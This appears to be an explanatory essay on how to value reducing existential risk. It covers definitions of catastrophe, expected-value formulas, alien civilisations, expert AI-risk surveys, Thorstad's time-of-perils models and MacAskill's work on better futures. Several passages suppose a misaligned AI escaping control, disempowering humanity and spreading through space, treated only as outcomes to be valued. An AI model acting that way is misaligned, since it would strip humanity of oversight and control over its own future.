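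Where a future falls on Forethought's scale also depends on how good one thinks the best futures could be. Suppose someone decides that the best feasible future is a hundred times better than they had thought, and changes no other opinion. A mediocre future that was at 5% falls to 0.05% and now counts as a catastrophe, although it is no worse than before.

### Whether an AI takeover is an extinction

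Even the extinction-only definition is ambiguous, because people disagree about whether AI systems could count as survivors. This disagreement came up in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of the future where we survive. "Our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life.

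Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill for Forethought, thought extinction in this sense was much less than 1% likely this century. He counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life and struggled to think of an AI disaster that no AI would survive. MacAskill suggested asking instead whether we pass a point of no return this century. For example, humans and most other mammals might die and no technologically capable species ever evolve again, so all life on Earth would end within about a billion years. He gave this a probability of 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for a global moratorium on AI development, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without a well-enforced moratorium.

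The three forecasts do not all concern the same event. Colbourn doubted that the AI systems that replaced us would count as life, or that they would matter morally if they did, so in Colbourn's view a superintelligence that wiped out the biosphere would have caused an extinction. Moorhouse would not call that an extinction. Part of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from their definitions, although Colbourn also thought a takeover very likely.

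Much of the argument was about consciousness. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the debate, said that a world of non-conscious AI systems without humans should count as an extinction. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that there would be many conscious AI systems if AI took over. Another participant, David Manheim, was surprised by this, because non-conscious systems would probably be simpler to build and more useful. Colbourn doubted that AI would be conscious because it shares no evolutionary history or biology with us. Moorhouse replied that he believes octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once, or a worm with a very basic nervous system already had it, in which case it should be easy to reproduce. This weakens the argument from ancestry, but it doesn't establish whether the AI systems that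 took over would be conscious, and Colbourn still thought it unlikely.

The choice of definition limits how much preventing extinction can raise the expected value of the future. If extinction is 1% likely and worth zero, removing the risk raises that expected value by about 1%. If extinction is 90% likely, removing the risk multiplies it by ten.

The definition of catastrophe also affects how we classify AI safety work. Under the debate's wording, as under a strict definition of survival in the SF model, most of this work counted as improving the futures in which "we" survive. To avoid this confusion, MacAskill divided the work into four kinds: ensuring that there is any future for Earth-originating intelligent life, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Only the first can have existential impact if catastrophe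 means total extinction, but the fourth can too if AI takeover also counts as a catastrophe.

### One action under three definitions

This example uses invented figures to show how much the result can depend on where we draw the line for catastrophe. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| Future | Value | Probability under the baseline | Probability under the action |
|---|---|---|---|
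| Extinction | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| AI takeover | 0.02 | 15% | 13% |
| Permanent autocracy | 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pluralist future | 0.5 | 50% | 52% |

The action moves two percentage points of probability from AI takeover to the pluralist future. This raises expected value from 0.283 to 0.2926, a gain of 0.0096, however catastrophe is defined.

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, P is 0.95 with or without the action, so the existential impact is zero and the whole gain is trajectory impact. If takeover also counts, the action raises P from 0.80 to 0.82. But a takeover is worth 0.02 rather than zero, so the two-part formula is no longer exact.

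To correct it, we start from the full expected value of an action, PK + (1 − P)D. The gain over the baseline is:

ΔEV_x = [P_xK_x + (1 − P_x)D_x] − [P_bK_b + (1 − P_b)D_b]

The halfway point from the earlier derivation, where only the chance of survival has changed, is now worth P_xK_b + (1 − P_x)D_b. Going from the baseline to the halfway point adds (P_x − P_b)K_b from the extra survival and loses (P_x − P_b)D_b from the catastrophes that no longer happen, which makes (P_x − P_b)(K_b − D_b) altogether. The rest of the way adds the change in K, weighted by the chance of survival, and the change in D, weighted by the chance of catastrophe. So:

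ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)(K_b − D_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(D_x − D_b)

The first part is still the existential impact, but it now measures how much better survival is than catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, as before. The third is the value of changing what happens after a catastrophe. If D is zero with and without the action, the third part is zero and the formula reduces to the published one.

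When takeover counts as a catastrophe, K_b is 0.35 and D_b is 0.015, so the existential impact is 0.02 × 0.335 = 0.0067. When autocracy counts too, only pluralist futures survive, K is 0.5 throughout, and D_b is 0.066. The existential impact is then 0.02 × 0.434, or about 0.0087. The full results are:

| What counts as catastrophe | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Change in value given catastrophe | Existential share |
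|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.0096 | 0 | 0% |
| Extinction and takeover | 0.0067 | 0.0030 | −0.0001 | About 70% |
| Extinction, takeover and autocracy | 0.0087 | 0 | 0.0009 | About 90% |

Each row corresponds to a proposed definition. With an expected future worth 0.283, Greaves's *ex ante* test at 90% counts anything worth less than about 0.028 as a catastrophe, which includes takeover but not autocracy. At 50%, the cutoff rises to about 0.14 and includes autocracy too. Forethought's threshold of 0.001 counts neither as a catastrophe, which gives the first row. This conflicts with part of the reason Forethought introduced the threshold, which was to make preventing a takeover count as work on survival. The threshold does that only if a takeover is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future, and here it is worth twenty times that.

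In the second row, trajectory impact (third column) is slightly positive even though no individual future has improved, because the extra surviving futures are all pluralist, which raises the average. Similarly, the fourth column is slightly negative because, with fewer takeovers, extinctions make up a larger share of the remaining catastrophes. In the third row, the action also removes takeovers, but here they are worse than the average catastrophe, so D rises.

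Setting D to zero causes only a small error here, raising the gain from 0.0096 to 0.0100 in both the second and third rows. The error grows with the value of the catastrophe that the action prevents. If an action moved two points from autocracy to the pluralist future, and the evaluator treated autocracy as a catastrophe with zero value, the calculated gain would again be 0.0100, but the true gain would be 0.0080.

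### Making a catastrophe less bad

The third part counts the value of improving futures in which a catastrophe happens, so it credits actions that neither prevent a catastrophe nor improve the futures without one. One example is choosing an AI system's goals so that it still produces something worthwhile even if it escapes control and disempowers humanity. Forethought lists this as one aim of deciding what values to give AI systems, and it falls under MacAskill's third kind of work, making AI-controlled futures better.

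If an action doubles the value of a takeover in the example from 0.02 to 0.04 and leaves every probability unchanged, expected value rises by 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003. Moving about 0.6 percentage points of probability from takeover to the pluralist future would add the same amount. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the gain is trajectory impact. If takeover also counts, the whole gain falls in the third part, and an evaluator who has set D to zero will give the action no credit.

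The third part matters most to people who expect a catastrophe, because its weight is 1 − P_x, the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 90%, raising D by 0.01 adds 0.009 to expected value, while raising K by the same amount adds only 0.001. If it is 10%, the figures are reversed. A pessimist may therefore have more reason than an optimist to try to influence what a hostile AI would do after winning, if that is possible.

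Making a catastrophe less bad makes preventing it slightly less valuable, because K_b − D_b is smaller. If takeover has a value of 0.04, moving two percentage points of probability from takeover to the pluralist future gains 0.0092 instead of 0.0096. If a catastrophe would leave a future worse than nothing, D is negative and preventing the catastrophe is worth more than K alone.

Including D also makes the choice of zero much less important. Every bracket in the three-part formula apart from 1 − P_x is a difference between two probabilities or two values, so adding the same number to the value of every future changes none of the three parts. In the two-part formula, which leaves out D, the same addition would change the existential impact, because no other value is subtracted from K_b. An evaluator who has estimated both K and D can put zero wherever is convenient, as long as it stays in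 the same place throughout and its position doesn't affect the definition of catastrophe.

### Civilisations that might replace ours

Human extinction would have a value of zero if it left the universe empty, because an empty universe contains nothing good or bad. But according to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a civilisation of non-human animals, extraterrestrials or uncontrolled AI might settle space if humanity died out.

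Forethought thinks that if humans died out but other life survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, was more doubtful in the symposium. He found it plausible that evolution doesn't tend to produce technological culture like ours, which would make another species very unlikely to replace us. If so, an engineered pandemic that killed every human might be the most important way for intelligent life from Earth to end.

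In the example, the human-run futures (autocratic and pluralist together) are worth 0.35 on average. Suppose that human extinction spares other species, and that half the time one of them builds a civilisation that does equally well. Extinction is then worth 0.175. Moving one percentage point from extinction to the pluralist future gains 0.00325 instead of 0.005, so preventing extinction is worth about a third less. If the replacement civilisation would do more harm than good, preventing extinction is worth more than it would be if no civilisation replaced humanity.

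Aliens complicate the zero point further, because they might want the same resources we do. Forethought thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. Since the SF model counts only the difference life from Earth makes to the universe, we have to compare anything we do with a star to what aliens would otherwise have done with it.

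Before thinking about aliens, let f be the expected value of our future and f\* the value of a best feasible one. Without us, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources we would have used. Forethought assumes that if we meet, we split those contested resources evenly, that both sides put resources to equally good use on average, and that value is proportional to resources. We then displace half of what the aliens would have used, which they would have turned into fA/2 of value. Subtracting this from both futures gives:

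F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

With invented figures of f = 0.1, f\* = 1 and A = 0.5, F falls from 0.1 to about 0.077. The difference we make by surviving falls from 0.1 to 0.075. The formula doesn't subtract the half of the contested resources that the aliens would keep from us. If f and f\* are what we would achieve with no competitors, that loss counts too, and on the same assumptions F is about 0.069.

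Aliens also complicate the definition of survival. Suppose an AI with worthless goals takes over Earth and spreads through space. In an otherwise empty universe, this outcome has zero value and counts as a failure to survive. If there are aliens, the AI takes resources they would have used well, which in the same example makes the universe 0.025 worse. That is well outside the 0.1-point band around zero, so the definition, taken literally, counts the takeover as survival and preventing it as work on flourishing.

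To avoid winning the argument by reclassifying work in this way, Forethought suggests moving the zero point to a world where non-sentient AI systems have taken over and spread through space in pursuit of a valueless goal, such as making paperclips. In a universe without aliens, this is close to the old zero, so little else changes. If there are aliens, extinction is now worth more than zero, because it leaves space open for them to settle.

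### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché defines two hypotheses. Civ-Saturation holds that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity founds one. Civ-Similarity holds that humanity's space-faring civilisation would produce about as much value as the others. Together they make up the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, according to which little would be lost if humanity never became space-faring.

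The follow-up post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* treats the hypothesis as about 75% correct, multiplying 84% for saturation by 90% for similarity. Extinction would then lose only about a quarter of the value it would lose in an empty universe. But a misaligned AI that spread through space would take resources from those other civilisations. The post therefore gives higher priority to stopping such an AI from becoming space-faring, and less value to preventing plain extinction. A definition that puts extinction and takeover in one category, with a single D, would hide this difference.

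Both hypotheses are open to dispute. Riché said in the symposium that the case for saturation depends on evidential decision theory, which lets us count the choices of our exact copies elsewhere as if they were our own. He thought it could be quite wrong under causal decision theory. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found similarity implausible because he could steer humanity towards the futures he judged best but had no influence over what aliens did. Riché replied that his claim was about the average value of each kind of civilisation, not about who could change it. He added that we know too little about how human or alien ancestry affects the far future to say the averages differ.

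MacAskill was sympathetic, and said that similar considerations had long made him favour trajectory work over preventing total extinction. But he doubted that anyone could fully accept the similarity claim while believing that our actions can make our own civilisation much better or worse. If work today could raise our civilisation's value above V, it isn't clear whether we should expect alien civilisations to have value V or the higher value. Riché replied that this hardly matters if all our efforts would change the value by less than 1%, although it might matter if we were choosing the moral values of the first superintelligence.

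They did agree that the hypothesis reduces the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. If we use Riché's 75% and count only extinction as a catastrophe, D_b is three quarters of K_b. The existential impact of preventing extinction is then a quarter of what it would be if D were zero. Trajectory impact stays the same, so the ratio of trajectory impact to existential impact is four times as large.

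## Estimating the change in the probability of survival

To calculate existential impact, an evaluator needs P_x − P_b, the change an action makes in the probability of survival. Most published figures on AI catastrophe give only the level of risk, 1 − P_b. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still doesn't know whether a particular grant would remove a tenth of it or a billionth. The level does set an upper limit on P_x − P_b, because no action can remove more risk than there is. It also lets the evaluator convert a proportional cut in risk into percentage points.

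### Surveys of the level

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

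*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording of the 2023 question, which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean in that round was 16.2%, so it rose much less than the median. An evaluator who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean rather than the median, because the probability of catastrophe is then the average of their probabilities.

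The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered its ninth set of questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, given rapid progress, was 15%.

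These questions concern different events. AI Impacts' wording roughly fits a definition of existential catastrophe that includes both extinction and AI takeover. But the wording also covers benign rule by AI systems, which a value-based definition leaves out, and it sets no end date. The Forecasting Research Institute's question fits none of the definitions of existential catastrophe, because civilisation could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and an AI system could seize permanent control without killing anyone.

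An older tournament shows how much the difference between catastrophe and extinction can matter. In 2022, as the institute recounts in a post written with Rose Hadshar, it asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) about both, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. Experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance and AI extinction 3%. The superforecasters' figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Using the catastrophe figure for extinction would overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of four to six.

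| Source | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median expert | Definition it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Extinction and takeover |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | None |
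| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | Extinction |

Estimates also vary widely around the medians. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of AI Impacts' latest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

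Survey estimates also depend on who responds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Among a self-selected audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was around 50%.

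### From the level to the change

The panel's two scenarios are the nearest these surveys come to measuring a change. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, a gap of eight percentage points. If speed alone caused that gap, a policy that lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 45%, and raised the chance of slow progress to match, would reduce the risk by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points. But the two kinds of world could differ in other ways, and a policy that slowed only the most careful companies might even raise the risk. The 0.4 points are also a change in the probability of deaths on a large scale, which isn't the same as a change in P.

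A study of 272 experts has the same limitation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trajectories continue. With pragmatic mitigations, only five kinds were still above 10%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts evidently thought that precautions would help, but counting the risks that drop below 10% doesn't show how far each one fell. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* also defines a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

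A low forecast also doesn't show that safety work is pointless. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If that is why their forecasts are low, these forecasters are assuming that people will do the kind of work a funder might be asked to support.

### What one more researcher adds

A simple model of an AI safety career starts with three probabilities: that very capable AI arrives in the relevant period, that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody worked on safety, and that the safety field prevents this catastrophe. With invented figures of 50%, 40% and 10%, the field reduces the risk by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%. If the field has 1,024 researchers and the reduction is divided equally among them, each has about one chance in 51,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

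That is the average impact, but someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal impact, the difference between having 1,024 researchers and having 1,025. The two are equal only if every researcher adds the same amount. More plausibly, the first researchers in a field take the most promising problems, so later researchers add less.

One way to model this is to assume that every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. Growing from one researcher to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so each is worth 0.2 points. The first doubling took one extra person and the last took 512. If d is the risk that a doubling removes and n is the number of researchers, one more person removes

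d × log₂((n + 1)/n) ≈ 1.44d/n

which comes to about one chance in 355,000. The average overstated the newcomer's effect about sevenfold.

The evaluator can also estimate the effect of the next doubling directly, without using the field's past record. If doubling the field would cut the remaining 18% risk by a twentieth, d is 0.9 percentage points, and one more researcher raises the probability of survival by about 1 in 79,000. A grant that adds ten researchers does about ten times as much, counting only researchers who would not have found funding elsewhere.

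Returns don't always diminish. If a problem needs a team of a certain size, the person who completes the team may add far more than the average. If a few exceptional people do most of the useful work, the typical researcher adds much less than the mean. A newcomer with no evidence about their own ability should still start from the mean contribution of the people who might join, because the expected value includes the chance of turning out to be exceptional. They should revise this estimate after a few years of work, when they will know more.

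This model can't produce a negative estimate, because it only multiplies positive numbers. But safety work can backfire, for example by giving decision-makers false confidence or training people who go on to build more dangerous systems. An evaluator has to assess those effects separately and subtract them.

### Later risk is part of K

Suppose the concerned and sceptical forecasters agree that a programme would cut the risk by a twentieth. The risk then falls by 1 percentage point on the concerned group's estimates and by 0.006 points on the sceptical group's, so the programme's existential impact seems to be 167 times larger for the concerned group. That conclusion holds only if both groups give K the same value, and K depends on the risk in every later century.

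The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. His Simple Model, taken from Ord, assumes that each century humanity survives is worth a constant amount v, that each century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. With a constant risk that never ends, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is zero, so P has to mean the chance of surviving this century, like S in the SF model.

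If humanity survives this century, it has gained v. It then has a 1 − r chance of gaining another v in the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of gaining one in the century after, and so on:

K = v[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ...] = v/r

The value of the whole future is P × K = (1 − r)v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises P by fr, so the existential impact is

fr × v/r = fv

and r cancels out. Two examples confirm this. At a risk of 20% per century, K is 5v, and halving this century's risk raises P by 0.1, for a gain of 0.5v. At 1% per century K is 100v, and halving the risk raises P by only 0.005, but the gain is again 0.5v. The higher risk gives the action more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the action saves by the same factor.

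On this model, the concerned and sceptical forecasters should value their programme equally if each group expects its own level of risk to continue in every later century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century of human existence. An absolute cut is worth less when the expected risk is higher. Removing one percentage point gains 0.05v when the risk is 20%, compared with v when it is 1%.

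Thorstad uses this result to argue against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. An action that lowered this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more. The argument doesn't depend on discounting future people or on an unusual decision theory, so it is harder for longtermists to dismiss than most.

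### Growing value and lasting safety

Thorstad's Simple Model is a special case of Tom Adamczewski's formula for the expected value of the future, which is the sum of P(t)N(t)Q(t) over all times t. P(t) is the probability that civilisation still exists at t, N(t) is the number of people alive and Q(t) is their average quality of life. The Simple Model fixes N(t)Q(t) at v and assumes that P(t) falls by the same proportion every century.

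The obvious change to the Simple Model is to let value grow. If the nth century from now is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth n² times as much, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth, compared with 0.1v in the Simple Model. If the risk is 0.2% per century, cutting it by a tenth is worth 50v and 49,950v respectively. Growth raises the value of survival far more for optimists about risk, because they expect humanity to reach the later centuries, where most of the value is.

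Another possibility is that an action lowers risk in every century, as a lasting international institution might. If the risk falls from r to (1 − f)r for all time, the gain is

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v. Thorstad thinks even 45v is not astronomical, and finds it hard to imagine that institutions founded today will still have successors in millions of years.

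Permanently cutting the extinction risk by a tenth raises P from 0.80 to 0.82 and K from 5v to about 5.56v. The existential impact is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v, and the trajectory impact is 0.82 × 0.56v, or about 0.46v. More than four fifths of the gain therefore counts as trajectory impact, although the action only prevents extinction. The evaluator could count more of the gain as existential impact by extending the period that P covers, say to a thousand years, but preventing later catastrophes would still count as trajectory impact.

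### The time of perils

Pessimists about this century usually believe that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation which discovers powerful technology goes through a time of perils, and either destroys itself or learns to limit what it does. If risk is high now and very low afterwards, K is enormous and the Simple Model's result no longer holds.

Suppose this century's risk is 20% and the risk in every later century is 0.01%. K is then v/0.0001 = 10,000v. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth raises P by two percentage points, which is worth 200v. The same two points were worth 0.1v when the risk stayed at 20% forever, so lowering the assumed risk in later centuries multiplies the existential impact by 2,000. A higher risk this century now also raises the impact. If it were 40%, the same proportional cut would be worth twice as much.

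How long the danger lasts matters as much as how low the risk then falls. With N perilous centuries, including this one, and a later risk of r_l, Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_safe

where V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l is the value of the safe period to a civilisation that reaches it. The first term never exceeds v, so almost all the value comes from the second, which shrinks rapidly as N grows. This is what a tenth off this century's 20% risk is worth:

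| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

A civilisation that faces a 20% existential risk in each of fifty centuries has about one chance in 70,000 of reaching safety, so surviving the first century hardly helps. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should try to enjoy their remaining days.

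Under this formula, a proportional cut in this century's risk is most valuable when r is about 1/N. If the danger lasts five centuries, that is a risk of 20% per century. Above that level, the same proportional cut removes more risk, but the lower chance of surviving the other four centuries outweighs this gain.

### Whether the danger will pass

A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction in the risk per century. Defenders of the Simple Model can point out that the pessimists' own argument seems to imply that risk will rise. The pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and technology will presumably become more powerful still.

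One answer is that humanity will become wiser. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad replies that these trends are far too weak. A united world would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a union would multiply the number of people their governments have to protect by less than seven. And voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

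The point about unity is weaker than it looks, because risk needn't fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. A modest increase in effort can remove a danger completely, as it did with smallpox. This shows that a large fall in risk is possible, but neither Sagan nor Ord explains in detail why it should happen soon or apply to every major risk at once.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument, based on economic growth. Some economists think pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than extra consumption. Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to existential risk. In his model, the risk at time t is

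δ_t = δ × C_t^ε × H_t^(−β)

where C_t is the output of consumption goods, H_t is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so an ideally managed society moves workers and research into safety. If consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety measures lower it, risk eventually falls towards zero.

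Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but doubts that it fits the risks pessimists fear most. Consumption drives climate change, but dangerous AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from new technology, which safety research also produces. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth, which is why Ord opposes developing it. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally. But safety is a global public good, so every country would rather let the others pay for it, and the world will probably spend too little on it.

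Thorstad mentions but sets aside the argument most relevant to AI safety, which is that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If this happened within the century, N would be 1, and preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth far more than the Simple Model implies. That value would also depend on what the authority did with its power. As in Strong World Government, the authority could make the future worse, by much more than 5%. Settling other star systems might also lower the risk, but not if hostile AI could follow the settlers.

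### Extrapolating a small constant risk

Even if risk does fall, 10,000v depends on extrapolating very far into the future. A risk of 0.01% per century implies an expected future of about a million years, and half of K comes from the period more than 690,000 years ahead. Nobody has data on the risks of civilisations that old. If the true risk were 0.1% per century, K would be ten times smaller, but people could hardly tell the two risks apart by living through several centuries of either.

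The uncertainty can also make K larger, though. Suppose later risk is equally likely to settle permanently at 1% or 0.01% per century. K is 100v in the first case and 10,000v in the second, for an average of 5,050v. Averaging the two risks first gives 0.505%, which wrongly implies a K of only 198v. After a thousand centuries, about 90% of the safer worlds would still survive, but only about one in 23,000 of the others. The longer humanity lasts, the more likely it is to be in a safer world, so the average risk among surviving worlds falls even though the risk within each is constant.

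This lets believers in astronomical value reply to Thorstad that they don't have to show the time of perils is likely. If there is a 1% chance that risk drops to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, K is about 105v. A two-point gain in the probability of survival is then worth 2.1v, 21 times its value in the Simple Model. If the chance of the drop is 10%, the gain is worth about 20v. Similarly, nearly all of the 10 billion years in Beckstead's estimate of humanity's expected duration come from a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years.

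A sceptic can reply that the 1% is a guess, yet it now accounts for 95% of K. The calculation also assumes that the action saves safe and dangerous worlds in the same proportion. If it mostly saves worlds that stay dangerous, because a society that barely avoids one disaster is likely to run into the next, the gain is much closer to 0.1v than to 2.1v.

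## Estimating the change in the value of surviving futures

Trajectory impact is P_x(K_x − K_b), so it depends on how much an action changes the average value of surviving futures. An evaluator has to estimate how good those futures would be under the baseline (K_b), how much the action would improve them, and how long the improvement would last. Evaluators can at least use surveys to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but they have little except philosophical argument for estimating K_b.

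The usual scale puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define the values in between using gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction, and they call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". A K_b of 0.1 therefore means surviving, without knowing which future will follow, is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

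A future can score low without being bleak. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that a great future could.

K_b also determines how much room there is for improvement. Using Forethought's illustrative figures of 80% for survival and 10% for K_b, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates that eliminating all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising K from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk. But these figures don't show how hard either task is, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is doubt about whether anyone can improve the long-run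 future.

### Why surviving futures might fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw can remove much of a society's value without most of its members noticing. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong. Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is happening now. People who oppose abortion can point to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals can point to tens of billions living in misery on farms.

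Even a rich and technologically advanced future could have such flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people from *Beyond Existential Risk*, and find many ways in which it could go wrong. Its citizens might own conscious digital minds as property. They might fill the world with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. They might let whoever reaches other star systems first keep them. Often there is no safe choice. For example, leaving the stars untouched would be ideal according to some environmentalist views, but would waste almost everything according to other moral views.

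To show how such flaws could combine, they suggest a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their published figures match a model with five factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. They usually define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile. That future would be worth about 0.64 (a calculation not in the essay), so K_b is about 5% of the best feasible future's value.

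The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a civilisation's wisdom might affect how well it does on all of them. If the five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth one sixth of the best, or about 17%. The number of factors matters even more. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of them, the average future would be worth less than 10^−20 of the best, so work on flourishing would be astronomically more important than work on survival. It also calls leaving out negative values a major mistake, since we could easily produce a future worse than nothing. The model shows how a few independent flaws could make K_b small, but we can't use it to estimate K_b.

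The rest of the argument is about which futures different moral views count as nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if few do. A view is very fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so by its standards an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the feasible value. To come close to the best future, people would have to use nearly all the resources in those galaxies in one of the best possible ways.

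Most views on which value has an upper limit are fussy too, although they seem more easygoing. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value is again almost proportional to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, whether the view is fussy depends largely on how it combines good things with bad. Suppose it adds up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each, and one flourishing solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on goods. Then one solar system's worth of suffering would stop the future from being mostly great, even in a civilisation spread across every reachable star.

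Only a view that subtracts bads from goods and then applies a low limit to the result is clearly easygoing. But it has its own strange implication. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bads, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

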